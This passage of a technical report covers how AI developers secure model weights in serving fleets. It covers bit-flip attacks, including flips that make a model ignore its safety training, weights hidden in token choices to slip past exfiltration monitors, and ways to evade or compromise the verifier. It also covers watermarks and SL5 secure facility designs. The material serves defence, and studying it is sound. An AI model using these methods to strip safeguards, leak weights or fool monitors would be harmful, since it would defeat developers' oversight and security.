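CoSAI advises checking a model after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it. Someone could still swap the file after the last check but before the loader reads it. The loader can prevent this by hashing the bytes as it copies them into memory.

After that, the loader may rearrange the weights and divide them among the accelerators, so the weights in memory no longer match the manifest. To check them, the company must first load the model on a trusted machine and record a reference hash for each accelerator's portion. A replica with 64 accelerators needs 64 hashes, and a new version of the loader may require a new set.

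### Changing weights in memory

Memory holds each bit as a small electric charge. A Rowhammer attack repeatedly reads one row of memory to disturb the charge in a neighboring row and flip bits there. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000, which flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory tested.

Flipping a single bit in an image classifier's weights reduced its accuracy from 80% to under 0.1%. The bit was the most significant one in a weight's exponent, and flipping it multiplied the weight by about 65,000. Flipping less significant bits made almost no difference.

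The attack needed unusual conditions. The attacker's program had to share the GPU with the victim's, and error correction, which can repair a single flipped bit, had to be off. Turning on error correction slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. The researchers saw no bit flips on an A100, a data center GPU with a different kind of memory.

A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction was no longer enough on the A6000. Its attack produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the first attack, sometimes several so close together that error correction failed. The researchers used these flips to take full control of the host. For weight security, that is worse than a broken model because someone who controls the host can try to copy the weights.

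The newer attack also failed on the GPUs with high-bandwidth memory that the team tested. Frontier models mostly run on accelerators with this memory, and the owners of those accelerators have little reason to let strangers' programs share them. The direct risk to a frontier fleet therefore looks low for now, though the team expects later work to extend the method to newer GPUs.

An attack that removed a model's safeguards but left it otherwise working normally would be harder to notice than one that ruined its accuracy. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found flipping as few as 5 to 25 chosen bits can make a language model ignore its safety training.

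An attacker whose code already runs inside the serving program can write to the memory directly, without needing to flip bits. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) demonstrated this in October on a small model. A malicious software library changed a few weights in GPU memory, and the model then gave a false answer to a question it had answered correctly before. The file on disk never changed, so checking its hash would not have detected the change in memory.

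Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a product that detects such changes, and they ran the demonstration in their own lab on a model they had built. The demonstration shows that the method works, but not how often attackers use it or how well the product would perform in a large fleet. Allowing only reviewed software on the host would have stopped the library from loading. Attestation would also help, unless the library was already part of the approved program.

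### Chips that miscalculate

Even without an attacker and with the weights intact, a defective chip can occasionally get a calculation wrong without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. At that rate, as with the repaired GPUs that failed attestation, about 6% of replicas with 64 accelerators each would have a faulty chip, though many of these chips might give a wrong result only rarely.

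Counts from training runs suggest how often engineers notice silent data corruption. Lockwood's *silent data corruption* reports that Meta found six cases in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. At the same rate, engineers would find about seven cases a day across a million accelerators.

These faults are hard to find because they can depend on the data, the voltage, the temperature and the chip's age. Meta uses three methods to find them. Tests during maintenance reach every machine within 45 to 60 days, and short tests that run alongside normal work cover the fleet in days. The third method looks for suspicious patterns in software errors, needs no test time, and outperformed the testing methods by 41%. A chip could still give wrong answers for days or weeks before any of these methods found it.

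*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports that errors in low-order bits are almost harmless, while the highest bits are the most sensitive. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested a medical language model on exam questions that it normally answered correctly. Flips in one range of higher bits changed the text in 84.9% of trials but the final answer in only 5.8%, because the model usually gave its answer before the error had spread. A test that checks only the final answer would therefore miss most of these errors.

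### Re-hashing and known-answer tests

Rehashing the weights in memory every hour takes little compute. If a terabyte of weights is split evenly across 64 accelerators and each can hash 10 GB per second (an assumed speed), the check takes about 1.6 seconds, or 0.04% of the hour. For a million accelerators at $2 an hour each, that time costs about $8 million a year.

The main weakness is that the host checks itself. An intruder who controls it can report the expected hash without computing anything. The company can require the host to include a fresh random number in each calculation, which makes old results useless, but the intruder can keep a clean copy of the weights on disk and hash that instead. Running the check inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) makes the result much harder to fake. Re-hashing also can't detect a chip that has the correct weights but miscalculates.

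A known-answer test checks the computation as well. Tahmasivand and colleagues' system, LM-Fix, gives the model a fixed input of about 200 tokens and has it produce one token. It compares the numbers from the model's last layer with a stored reference and counts any difference as a fault. LM-Fix caught over 94% of single flipped bits and nearly all cases with several flips. The flips it missed were mostly in low-order bits. Running the test after every user prompt added 1% to 7.7% to the computing time.

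LM-Fix can also repair the damage without reloading the whole model. It finds the faulty layer, then the affected rows and columns, and calculates the original weights from stored reference data. This was over 100 times as fast as a full reload and took 1.9% to 5% extra memory. This kind of repair makes sense for random errors, but after a suspected attack, a full reload on a clean host is safer because an attacker who changed the weights may have changed the repair program too.

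Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that testing less often could be enough, partly because the first GPU Rowhammer attack took about 30 hours to search each section of memory. GPUThor finds bit flips far more often, which weakens this argument for the GPUs that GPUThor works on.

The test also needs identical results every time, but language models' outputs often vary slightly in production. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) lists this variation among the difficulties in tracing how errors spread. Small rounding differences arise when a host batches requests differently or uses another type of chip. Engineers can run the test in a fixed batch and keep a separate reference result for each chip type and software version. If they tolerate small differences, a small malicious change may pass.

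An intruder could also recognize a fixed test input and send it to an unaltered model. Keeping the test inputs secret and changing them makes this harder, as does comparing answers to ordinary requests with those of a trusted replica.

| Problem | Hash of the file | Hash of memory | Known-answer test | Quality test through the public service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered file | Yes | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
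| Weights changed in memory | No | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Chip that miscalculates | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Faulty choice of tokens | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | No | No | No | Sometimes |

The last two rows include two of Anthropic's faults. A test like LM-Fix would have missed the compiler bug because it compares numbers from before the model selects a token, and the bug was in the selection step. Engineers would need a second test for that step. After the fault that produced odd characters, Anthropic added an automated test for nonsense output, according to Educative.

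### Rolling back a bad version

Once a check fails on many hosts, the company usually has to return them to an earlier version. A careful rollback would go like this:

1. The router stops sending requests to the suspect replicas, which protects users within seconds.
2. Engineers halt the rollout and automatic scaling, so that no new replicas start with the bad version.
3. They use the signed conversion records to find the last good version. If a conversion host altered the weights, every file it produced is suspect.
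4. Two people approve a signed instruction that names the older version's root hash.
5. Hosts load that version in groups. Each has to pass a hash check and a known-answer test before it receives requests.
6. If the cause may be an attack, investigators keep a few bad replicas running in isolation, because restarting them would erase the evidence in memory.

A rollback has to restore the older weights together with the serving software that matches them. If only a few hosts fail, the cause is more likely to be a bad chip or a local intrusion, and engineers should take those hosts out of service instead of changing the version everywhere.

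How quickly a company can change the weights across its fleet depends on its spare capacity. If loading takes 8.8 minutes, as in LMSYS's test from a local disk, changing the whole fleet 5% at a time takes almost three hours. Changing 25% at a time takes about 35 minutes, but a quarter of the fleet is out of service throughout. The company also needs to keep the previous version near the hosts, which doubles the disk space needed and leaves another copy to protect.

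An old version's signature stays valid, so an attacker who controls the deployment software could roll servers back to a model with weaker safeguards and still pass every hash check. To prevent this, servers need a signed list of the versions currently allowed. The list carries a number that increases with each update, and servers must reject any list with a lower number than the last one they saw. A legitimate rollback then requires a new list that permits the old version.

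## Detecting leaked weights by re-running answers

A server can pass every hash check and known-answer test while an intruder on it copies the weights. Egress limits make it hard to send out a terabyte of weights, but the server still has to send answers to customers, and the intruder could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. An accomplice with an ordinary account could then collect the answers and reassemble the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies how to prevent this.

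A model usually has several reasonable next tokens, and software on the host picks one at random. An intruder who controls the host could make those picks carry information while the text still reads normally. Filters that look for strange text could therefore miss the theft.

### How the check works

The picks aren't truly random. Software computes them from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same model, text and seed can work out which token the host should have picked. The defense uses this as follows:

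1. The server that passes messages between customers and hosts logs every request and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and software.
2. A separate verification server chooses a random sample from the log.
3. It runs each request and its answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out the expected token at every position.
4. Where the served token differs, it estimates how likely normal numerical variation was to cause the difference.
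5. The security team investigates answers, accounts or machines with too many unlikely tokens.

In step 3, the verifier reads the answer the customer received instead of generating its own. If it generated its own, one different token could change all the tokens after it. Reading is also typically three to ten times as fast as generating, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

### Why identical models give different answers

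Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

A GPU that repeats the same job normally gets the same result. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 repetitions of one matrix multiplication matched to the last bit. As Willison highlighted, results vary mainly because the number of requests in a batch changes with server load, which can change the order of additions. Different chips and software versions can have the same effect.

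These differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched when a verifier used the same seed. It also cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, although the software always chose the most likely token.

### The two estimators

Rinberg and colleagues give one estimator for each of two common ways of picking tokens.

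The inverse probability transform lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability. The seed selects a point, and the host picks the token at that point. Suppose token A covers 0 to 0.60, B covers 0.60 to 0.90, C covers the rest, and the seed selects 0.595. The host should pick A, but a slight error in the probabilities could move the boundary and lead the host to pick B. The estimator centers a bell curve on 0.595 and measures how much of the curve lies over each token's segment. With a standard deviation of 0.01, B gets 31% and C almost nothing, so an honest host could plausibly have picked B, but not C.

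The Gumbel-Max method adds a random amount, computed from the seed, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Its estimator calculates the probability that small errors in the scores would push the served token above the expected one. Rinberg and colleagues used this estimator in all their experiments because the serving program vLLM picks tokens with the Gumbel-Max method.

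On one model, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model ranked the token before adding the random amounts. A low-scoring token is "suspicious" if it ranked near the top and "dangerous" if it didn't.

The number of tokens the check would accept at each position limits how much a thief can send. If the check accepts only one token, that position carries no hidden information. If it accepts two, the choice between them carries one bit, and a choice among eight carries three.

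### What the company has to trust

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The verifier runs honest code | An intruder can make it approve everything |
| The log is complete, and nobody can alter it | The thief sends data in answers that the verifier never sees |
| Nobody can predict or influence the sample | The thief uses only answers that will go unchecked |
| The verifier can't leak the weights itself | The defense gives the thief another way out |
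| The intruder can't choose the seeds | The choice of seed can carry the hidden data |

Rinberg and colleagues also assume that no answer leaves without a matching request, and that the thief can't signal in other ways, such as through the timing of answers. The verifier is easier to protect than an ordinary host because it doesn't have to be fast or serve customers directly. It can run simpler software inside a TEE and send out little more than a verdict, but it holds another complete copy of the weights.

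### Results and cost

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the amount of data a thief could send undetected to under 0.5% of the unchecked maximum. In their example of a company that serves a one-terabyte model and sends out about a terabyte of data a day, the check would increase the time needed to steal the model from about one day to more than 200.

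Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate for this result as 0.01 (1%) in the abstract but 0.01% in the list of contributions. If a company checked a billion honest tokens a day, the first rate would produce 10 million false alarms and the second 100,000. Staff couldn't review that many alarms one by one, so the company would have to combine the evidence from many tokens. Rinberg and colleagues leave the method to each operator.

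Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show how much that choice matters. They tested a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. Over 250 answers, it gave a false alarm in at least 98% of honest runs on each of the four models. It also missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed this rule, but an operator might easily have chosen it.

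The replacement keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when answers contain differences that honest servers rarely produce, falls otherwise, and triggers an alarm at 200. As long as honest traffic resembles the traffic used to set it up, the chance that it ever gives a false alarm is at most 1%. It caught every attack by an intruder without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

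An intruder who knows the seed can imitate honest variation more closely. On Qwen3-32B, the new method always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. Honest servers disagreed roughly three times as often on that model, which made the leak harder to distinguish from honest variation. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Most frontier models have this design, so the result is discouraging, but four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

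Rinberg and colleagues describe the additional cost as minimal but don't measure it. The average request on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, has 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer. If generating a token costs five times as much as reading one, serving that request costs as much as reading 8,400 tokens. Re-running it means reading all 6,000 tokens, which costs 71% as much. Checking 1% of requests would therefore add roughly 0.7% to the computing bill, or $125 million a year for a million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each.

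A company may be able to check only a small sample of its answers. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, however large the total. But a single compromised replica out of 16,000 produces only about 0.006% of the answers, so a 99% chance of including one of them requires a sample of about 74,000. Sampling each replica separately is more efficient. A single answer with an unexpected token isn't enough to show a leak, because 41% to 87% of honest answers in the newer tests contained at least one.

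### Removing the honest variation

An intruder is easier to detect if honest servers always produce identical results. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most models tested did so when the chip type, software, division of work among chips and batch size were the same. A company could record these details and repeat the calculation exactly. The main exceptions were models that used certain programs for handling rounded weights.

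Alternatively, the serving software can run in a mode that gives the same result for any batch size. According to *Vosti* (2026), vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek have brought such modes into production. Cankaya reports that an early version reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek claims very little loss for its own.

Both approaches are harder to use in a fleet with mixed hardware. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, allowing for two types of NVIDIA GPU made small changes in settings harder to detect on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A company like Anthropic, which uses three makes of accelerator, would probably need a separate verifier for each.

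### Adding up the leak across a fleet

An unchecked token can carry about 16 bits, so a limit of 0.5% allows about 0.08 bits per token. Multiplying that by the fleet's daily token output gives the most that could leak in a day. Consider a hypothetical company that generates 2 trillion tokens a day (roughly ten times OpenRouter's output) on 16,000 replicas at 40 sites.

| What the intruder controls | Tokens generated per day | Hidden data per day | Time to leak 1 TB |
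|---|---|---|---|
| 1 replica | 125 million | 1.25 MB | 2,200 years |
| 1 site (400 replicas) | 50 billion | 500 MB | 5.5 years |
| The whole fleet | 2 trillion | 20 GB | 50 days |

An alarm that goes off when one replica leaks 10 MB in a day would not go off in any of the three cases. One flaw in shared serving software could give an intruder access to the whole fleet, and each replica could then send a different piece of the model. The company therefore needs to add up leakage across all sites, cloud providers, and products that share weights, such as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for as long as those weights are worth stealing.

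These are worst-case times because they assume the thief can read every answer. If the thief's accounts received 1% of the answers, leaking a terabyte from the whole fleet would take almost 14 years. Limits on accounts therefore help, as do limits on servers.

### Compressing weights for theft

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. Companies limit how much they round a model's weights because the model has to work immediately. A thief can round them much further and repair the damage later with more training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far this could go.

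Researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair, it scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. The repair used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, though the researchers did much less to repair it.

Brown and colleagues then estimated how long it would take to steal a model like GPT-4, with an assumed 1.8 trillion weights. They gave the thief 200,000 accounts and assumed that a tenth of the data sent to them was hidden weights. These times follow from their formula:

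| What each account receives daily | Uncompressed weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, the text-only theft would succeed 0.2% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it.

The 32-fold figure is optimistic for the thief because it leaves half a bit per weight, and the small Qwen model had already dropped to 48.4% at 0.58 bits. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may compress better, perhaps 160-fold for Llama-3-70B, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and didn't test that model's answers. Companies also often serve weights already rounded to 8 bits or fewer, so compression would shrink them less. At 1.15 bits per weight,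 a one-terabyte model would shrink to 144 GB, and the 50 days in the fleet example would fall to about seven.

Re-running answers would still slow the theft considerably. Brown and colleagues' model allows almost 5 hidden bits per word of text, and re-running answers would limit this to 0.08 bits per token, or about 0.1 per word. At that rate, the compressed text-only theft would take more than 20 years instead of 188 days. But the published tests cover only text, and images and audio carry far more data. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's hosts separate from the machines that send finished images and audio to users, so that an intruder on the model's hosts can't use the larger files.

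### Forensic watermarks

Brown and colleagues tested three defenses that change the weights. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Another defense regularly rearranged the weights so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. It failed because a thief could largely undo the changes.

They prefer the third, a forensic watermark. The owner makes tiny changes to selected weights in each copy to encode the time and the data center or server. If the model turns up elsewhere, the owner can read the mark and learn when and where the theft happened.

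Marking one layer took a tenth of a second on an A100 GPU. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the encoded bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the full message. But the researchers didn't test deliberate removal, and they report no test of whether the mark survives the extreme compression they expect thieves to use. Each marked copy would also need its own entry in the signed list of hashes.

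A watermark is useful for an investigation, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the stolen model. It also can't help if the thief keeps the weights secret, as a foreign intelligence service probably would.

### What the method misses

Re-running answers doesn't detect someone who removes a disk, copies a backup or sends the weights through a maintenance connection. Like a limit on bandwidth, it also offers little protection for small secrets such as data keys. At 0.03 bits per token, a 32-byte key would fit in about 8,500 tokens, or 14 answers of average length.

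An intruder who compromises the verifier can approve their own answers. If the verifier runs the same software as the hosts, one flaw could expose both. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a separate team and separate software, or using a version of the code from before the break-in. The last option works only if the company knows when the break-in happened.

The check also conflicts with promises not to keep customers' data, because the verifier needs the full request and answer. A hash of the conversation would prove that nobody had altered it, but the verifier couldn't re-run the conversation from the hash alone. Rinberg and colleagues propose counting suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms. This limits what investigators see, but the verifier still needs the log. Exempting customers with a no-retention agreement would be risky, since a thief could open such an account.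 A better compromise would be to re-run a random sample immediately inside a TEE, keep only the scores and delete the text.

Data laws and cloud arrangements also limit where the check can run and who can run it. If prompts have to stay in the EU, the verifier and its copy of the weights must be there too. On Bedrock, where Anthropic can't see prompts or answers, Amazon would have to run the check.

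## Two designs for protection against the strongest states

Re-running answers slows theft from a host that still serves the public. Two designs from 2026 sacrifice much of that service and aim to stop attackers in RAND's top class, the most capable states running their highest-priority operations. One is a draft standard for AI companies' internal networks, and the other is RAND's plan for a purpose-built data center.

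### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group including security staff from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data center operators, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of anything public. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, using access that a state has built up over decades.

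The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to a US government catalog of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that publishes the catalog, listed Thiergart on the agenda of a July workshop on AI data center security.

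The main intended user is a company close to automating its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that such a company's best model would be worth more as a researcher than as a product. Their design therefore keeps all work on the model, including its use by staff, within an air-gapped network that can join several sites over encrypted links.

Within this network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves". Training, inference and any other work that reads the weights directly must happen inside one. Each enclave occupies a single facility. A company can have several enclaves, but it can't connect them directly over a network.

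An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed, and nobody can write and run code interactively there. This prevents a researcher from opening a shell and copying the weights, but every bug fix also has to be tested and signed. If the model designs an experiment, the experiment runs on a confined machine outside the enclave.

The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. They allow no wireless devices and have windows only where safety codes require them. Enclave hosts sit in shielded racks that weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold drop in power, so that an eavesdropper can't learn secrets from the signals the chips give off.

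### The cap on outgoing data

Hardware restricts how much data can leave an enclave per second. Unlike a software egress limit, this limit should keep working even if an undetected intruder controls every host inside. A transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive.

The draft leaves companies to choose a limit that would make stealing a model of their model's size take unacceptably long. Thiergart and colleagues list the specific thresholds as an open question. This table shows what different limits would mean for a one-terabyte model, assuming four bytes of text per token. The last column uses 144 GB, the same model's size at 1.15 bits per weight, which Brown and colleagues reached on a small model.

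| Time to send out 1 TB | Cap | Text allowed per day | Time if the thief compresses the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 254 kilobits per second | 684 million tokens | 53 days |
| 10 years | 25 kilobits per second | 68 million tokens | 1.4 years |
| 100 years | 2.5 kilobits per second | 6.8 million tokens | 14 years |

In the earlier fleet example, each replica generated 125 million tokens a day. A ten-year cap would let out only about half of one replica's output. The draft suggests ways to use less of the allowance, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. If nine-tenths of the tokens were reasoning, the same cap would cover about five replicas. The company can also put systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave, or have the strong model write a short research plan for weaker models outside to carry out.

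The cap does little to protect small secrets. The draft also aims to protect research ideas and software, and a valuable idea might fit on one page. For these, the company depends on its staff and on the air gap around the whole network.

### Two-person rules and private vetting

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary staff to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. It has separate two-person rules for commands and for rooms:

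- **Commands:** Two authorized people must approve sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them. At least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company decides which commands count and enforces the rule technically, for example by splitting a secret between the two people.
- **Rooms:** Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs everything they do.

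These escorts would have far more at stake than Microsoft's $18-an-hour escorts did, though a custodian may not understand a vendor's repair any better.

Keeping two custodians on duty around the clock takes about ten people per site, allowing for leave, so five enclaves would need 50. Nevo's example also has 50 people, and the company is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that at least two are willing to steal is 26%. Separate enclaves reduce that chance to about 8% if both people must work at the same site. The true figure could be higher because the second approver doesn't have to be a custodian.

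The protection depends heavily on how well a company can vet these people. Each employee fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's questionnaire for security clearances, and the company interviews references for the top two levels. It repeats the screening every 13 months for custodians and every 18 months for the lowest level. But a private company can use only sources lawfully open to it, which presumably exclude intelligence files on foreign recruiters.

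Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and ask whether SL5 needs the government's help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also question whether California and Illinois law would permit the monitoring they propose, and whether a company's own security chief can meaningfully certify its buildings. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government must take responsibility for the labs' security instead of leaving it to private business decisions.

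Government vetting would probably be better, but it didn't stop Harold Martin, so the two-person rules would be necessary either way.

### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a facility built to SL5 that only runs trained models. The facility uses three main techniques to protect the weights, the algorithms and the users' data.

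Partitioning divides the system into separate realms, so that an intruder in the realm that receives requests doesn't automatically reach the one that holds the weights. One-way data diodes connect the realms. Formal verification proves mathematically that the protocols for passing messages between realms follow their specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing checks only the inputs someone thought to try.

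A proof applies only to the system that engineers described. If the description leaves out power consumption, the proof can't rule out a leak through it. Changing the program can also invalidate the proof. This is a good reason for RAND's decision to freeze the software and include only the features that inference needs. A commercial developer that changes its serving software every week would have to redo some of the proofs each time.

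*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation by RAND's Steve Comer and the security engineer William Young, explains some of the thinking behind such a facility. In their method, designers begin with the steps a data center must perform and remove every feature those steps don't need. Comer and Young argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside", and they compare the result of their method to a factory.

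Their choices include custom equipment, few people on site, restricted physical deliveries, and service that can be delayed or intermittent. They also list "no networking", which may mean no ordinary network software, because diodes still move data between machines.

### Requests, updates and costs

The draft standard covers the whole life of a model inside the company, while RAND's facility receives a model trained elsewhere. RAND's design therefore has the same problem OpenAI had at Los Alamos, which is that a thief who can't reach the secure copy can try to steal the original. A developer would have to protect its training cluster equally well, perhaps by following the draft standard there.

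| | SL5 draft standard | RAND's data center |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | The company's researchers and AI agents | National security and emergency response users, and pilot projects |
| How a request gets in | From a terminal on the air-gapped network | Probably through an inbound diode |
| How an answer gets out | Through the enclave's capped connection | Probably through a separate outbound diode |
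| How new weights arrive | Training in the enclave, or an encrypted drive from another one | A controlled delivery from outside |
| How software changes | Testing and signing before each change | Rarely, because the software is fixed |

An inbound diode can't carry answers back, so a service that replies to users needs a second diode for output. An attacker who takes over the part that runs the model could still hide weights in the answers, so the outgoing side would also need a cap like the draft's or a check like Rinberg and colleagues'. SERDP-ESTCP, a pair of Pentagon environmental research programs that looked at diodes for monitoring energy use, warns that diodes may not suit systems that need a two-way connection and can be too slow for data-heavy ones.

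A company with five enclaves would need to carry each new model to the other four on a drive. If the new version were faulty, every site would need either a protected copy of the old one or another delivery.

Cost estimates are rough. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, puts full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars and suggests that the government own them and run them with private partners, as it does the national laboratories. He would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, similar to RAND's proposal. Tens of billions is several quarters of Anthropic's current spending on computing, so a leading developer could afford a full-scale facility but might not want to pay for it. Nevo notes that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its rivals don't.

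The larger drawback for a commercial developer may be lost speed and flexibility. Engineers couldn't log in to investigate a fault, and a site with fixed software wouldn't get the steady improvements that make serving cheaper.

### Chips and links that may not be good enough

The draft requires the accelerator, rather than its host, to control access to the accelerator's memory, check that all code is signed, and decrypt data only after blocking the host from reading it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do not meet this requirement because their memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the host's processor. TEE.fail and similar attacks have already broken such TEEs.

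An intruder who controls the host might run signed, approved operations that are each harmless alone in an order that copies out the weights, which the draft calls a composition attack. The accelerator could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved sequence. Engineers could instead merge many operations into one larger program and verify that it leaks nothing, but this makes the software harder to write.

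Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, means the owner doesn't have to trust the host's processor, and the accelerator's firmware checks the order of operations. Such a design takes years to become a commercial chip, and companies have to request the features before the chipmaker finishes designing the chip. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be ready in time.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, agrees that TEEs weren't built for sustained attacks by very capable adversaries. It proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights, does all the computation inside and allows little more than requests for answers. The design would remove the general-purpose software that makes today's TEEs hard to secure, but it is still a proposal.

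RAND, by contrast, believes its data center could be built today with proven technologies. The two positions are compatible if RAND's facility relies more on its walls, diodes and fixed software than on the chip's ability to resist its host. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so its claim is more convincing for the individual technologies than for a complete facility that runs a frontier model.

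Long-distance links are another weak point in the draft. Traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that even this would stop a capable state. A compromised link wouldn't directly expose the weights, which stay inside the enclaves, but it could reveal research and the model's answers and give an attacker a way into the network. If the links aren't safe enough, an office in San Francisco couldn't use a model hosted in another US state, and staff would have to relocate to the model's site.

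Two devices in series also fail more often than one. If each is down 0.1% of the time and the link closes whenever either fails, the site loses about 17 hours of connection a year. The draft also leaves open how to add backups safely.

### Which customers could use them

Neither design could run ChatGPT or the public version of Claude. The draft allows no publicly accessible parts on its network, and RAND concludes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its data center unsuitable for general use.

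Relaxing the draft's ban on public access wouldn't be enough. The hypothetical company in the earlier example generates 2 trillion tokens a day, or about 8 TB of text, which is eight times the size of its one-terabyte model. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output, as the draft acknowledges. Under a ten-year cap, the company would need about 29,000 enclaves to send that text each day. An intruder who got into all of them through shared software could take a different piece of the weights from each and have the whole model in hours.

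Public prompts are a problem too. The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for attacks on the model. Two trillion tokens a day, at 600 tokens per answer, is 3.3 billion answers. If screening flagged one prompt in a thousand, people would have 3.3 million to review each day, although the draft allows a company to check only a sample. Thiergart and colleagues also concede that current screening can't reliably stop sophisticated attackers.

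A ten-year cap is much more workable for a closed group. It allows about 114,000 answers of 600 tokens a day, or about 11 per analyst at an agency with 10,000 analysts. Intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories would give up the least, because they already work in guarded buildings on isolated networks. Some private customers could also accept the delays. A drug company might submit a research question and collect the result the next day, and a software company might have the model search its code for flaws overnight.

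Emergency response is a less obvious fit, even though RAND recommends it. A disaster agency may value a model that nobody could have tampered with, but it can't wait out interruptions in service. It would need spare capacity and a direct connection, or an ordinary model as a backup.

### Splitting a fleet by model capability

A developer could keep its strongest model in a few highly secure sites and serve weaker models from its ordinary fleet. The draft standard already takes this approach within a company, since its strictest rules apply only to "covered models" above a capability threshold, and lower-risk models run outside the enclaves. Google does something similar by sending its smaller Flash models to customers' buildings.

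The exposure formula shows the possible gain. Seven ordinary trust domains, each with an invented yearly risk of 1%, plus a 5% risk from a shared cause, gave an 11% yearly chance of losing the weights. Two secure sites at 0.5% each, plus a 1% risk from a shared cause, would lower that chance to 2%. The weaker model would still face the 11% risk, but losing it would do less harm.

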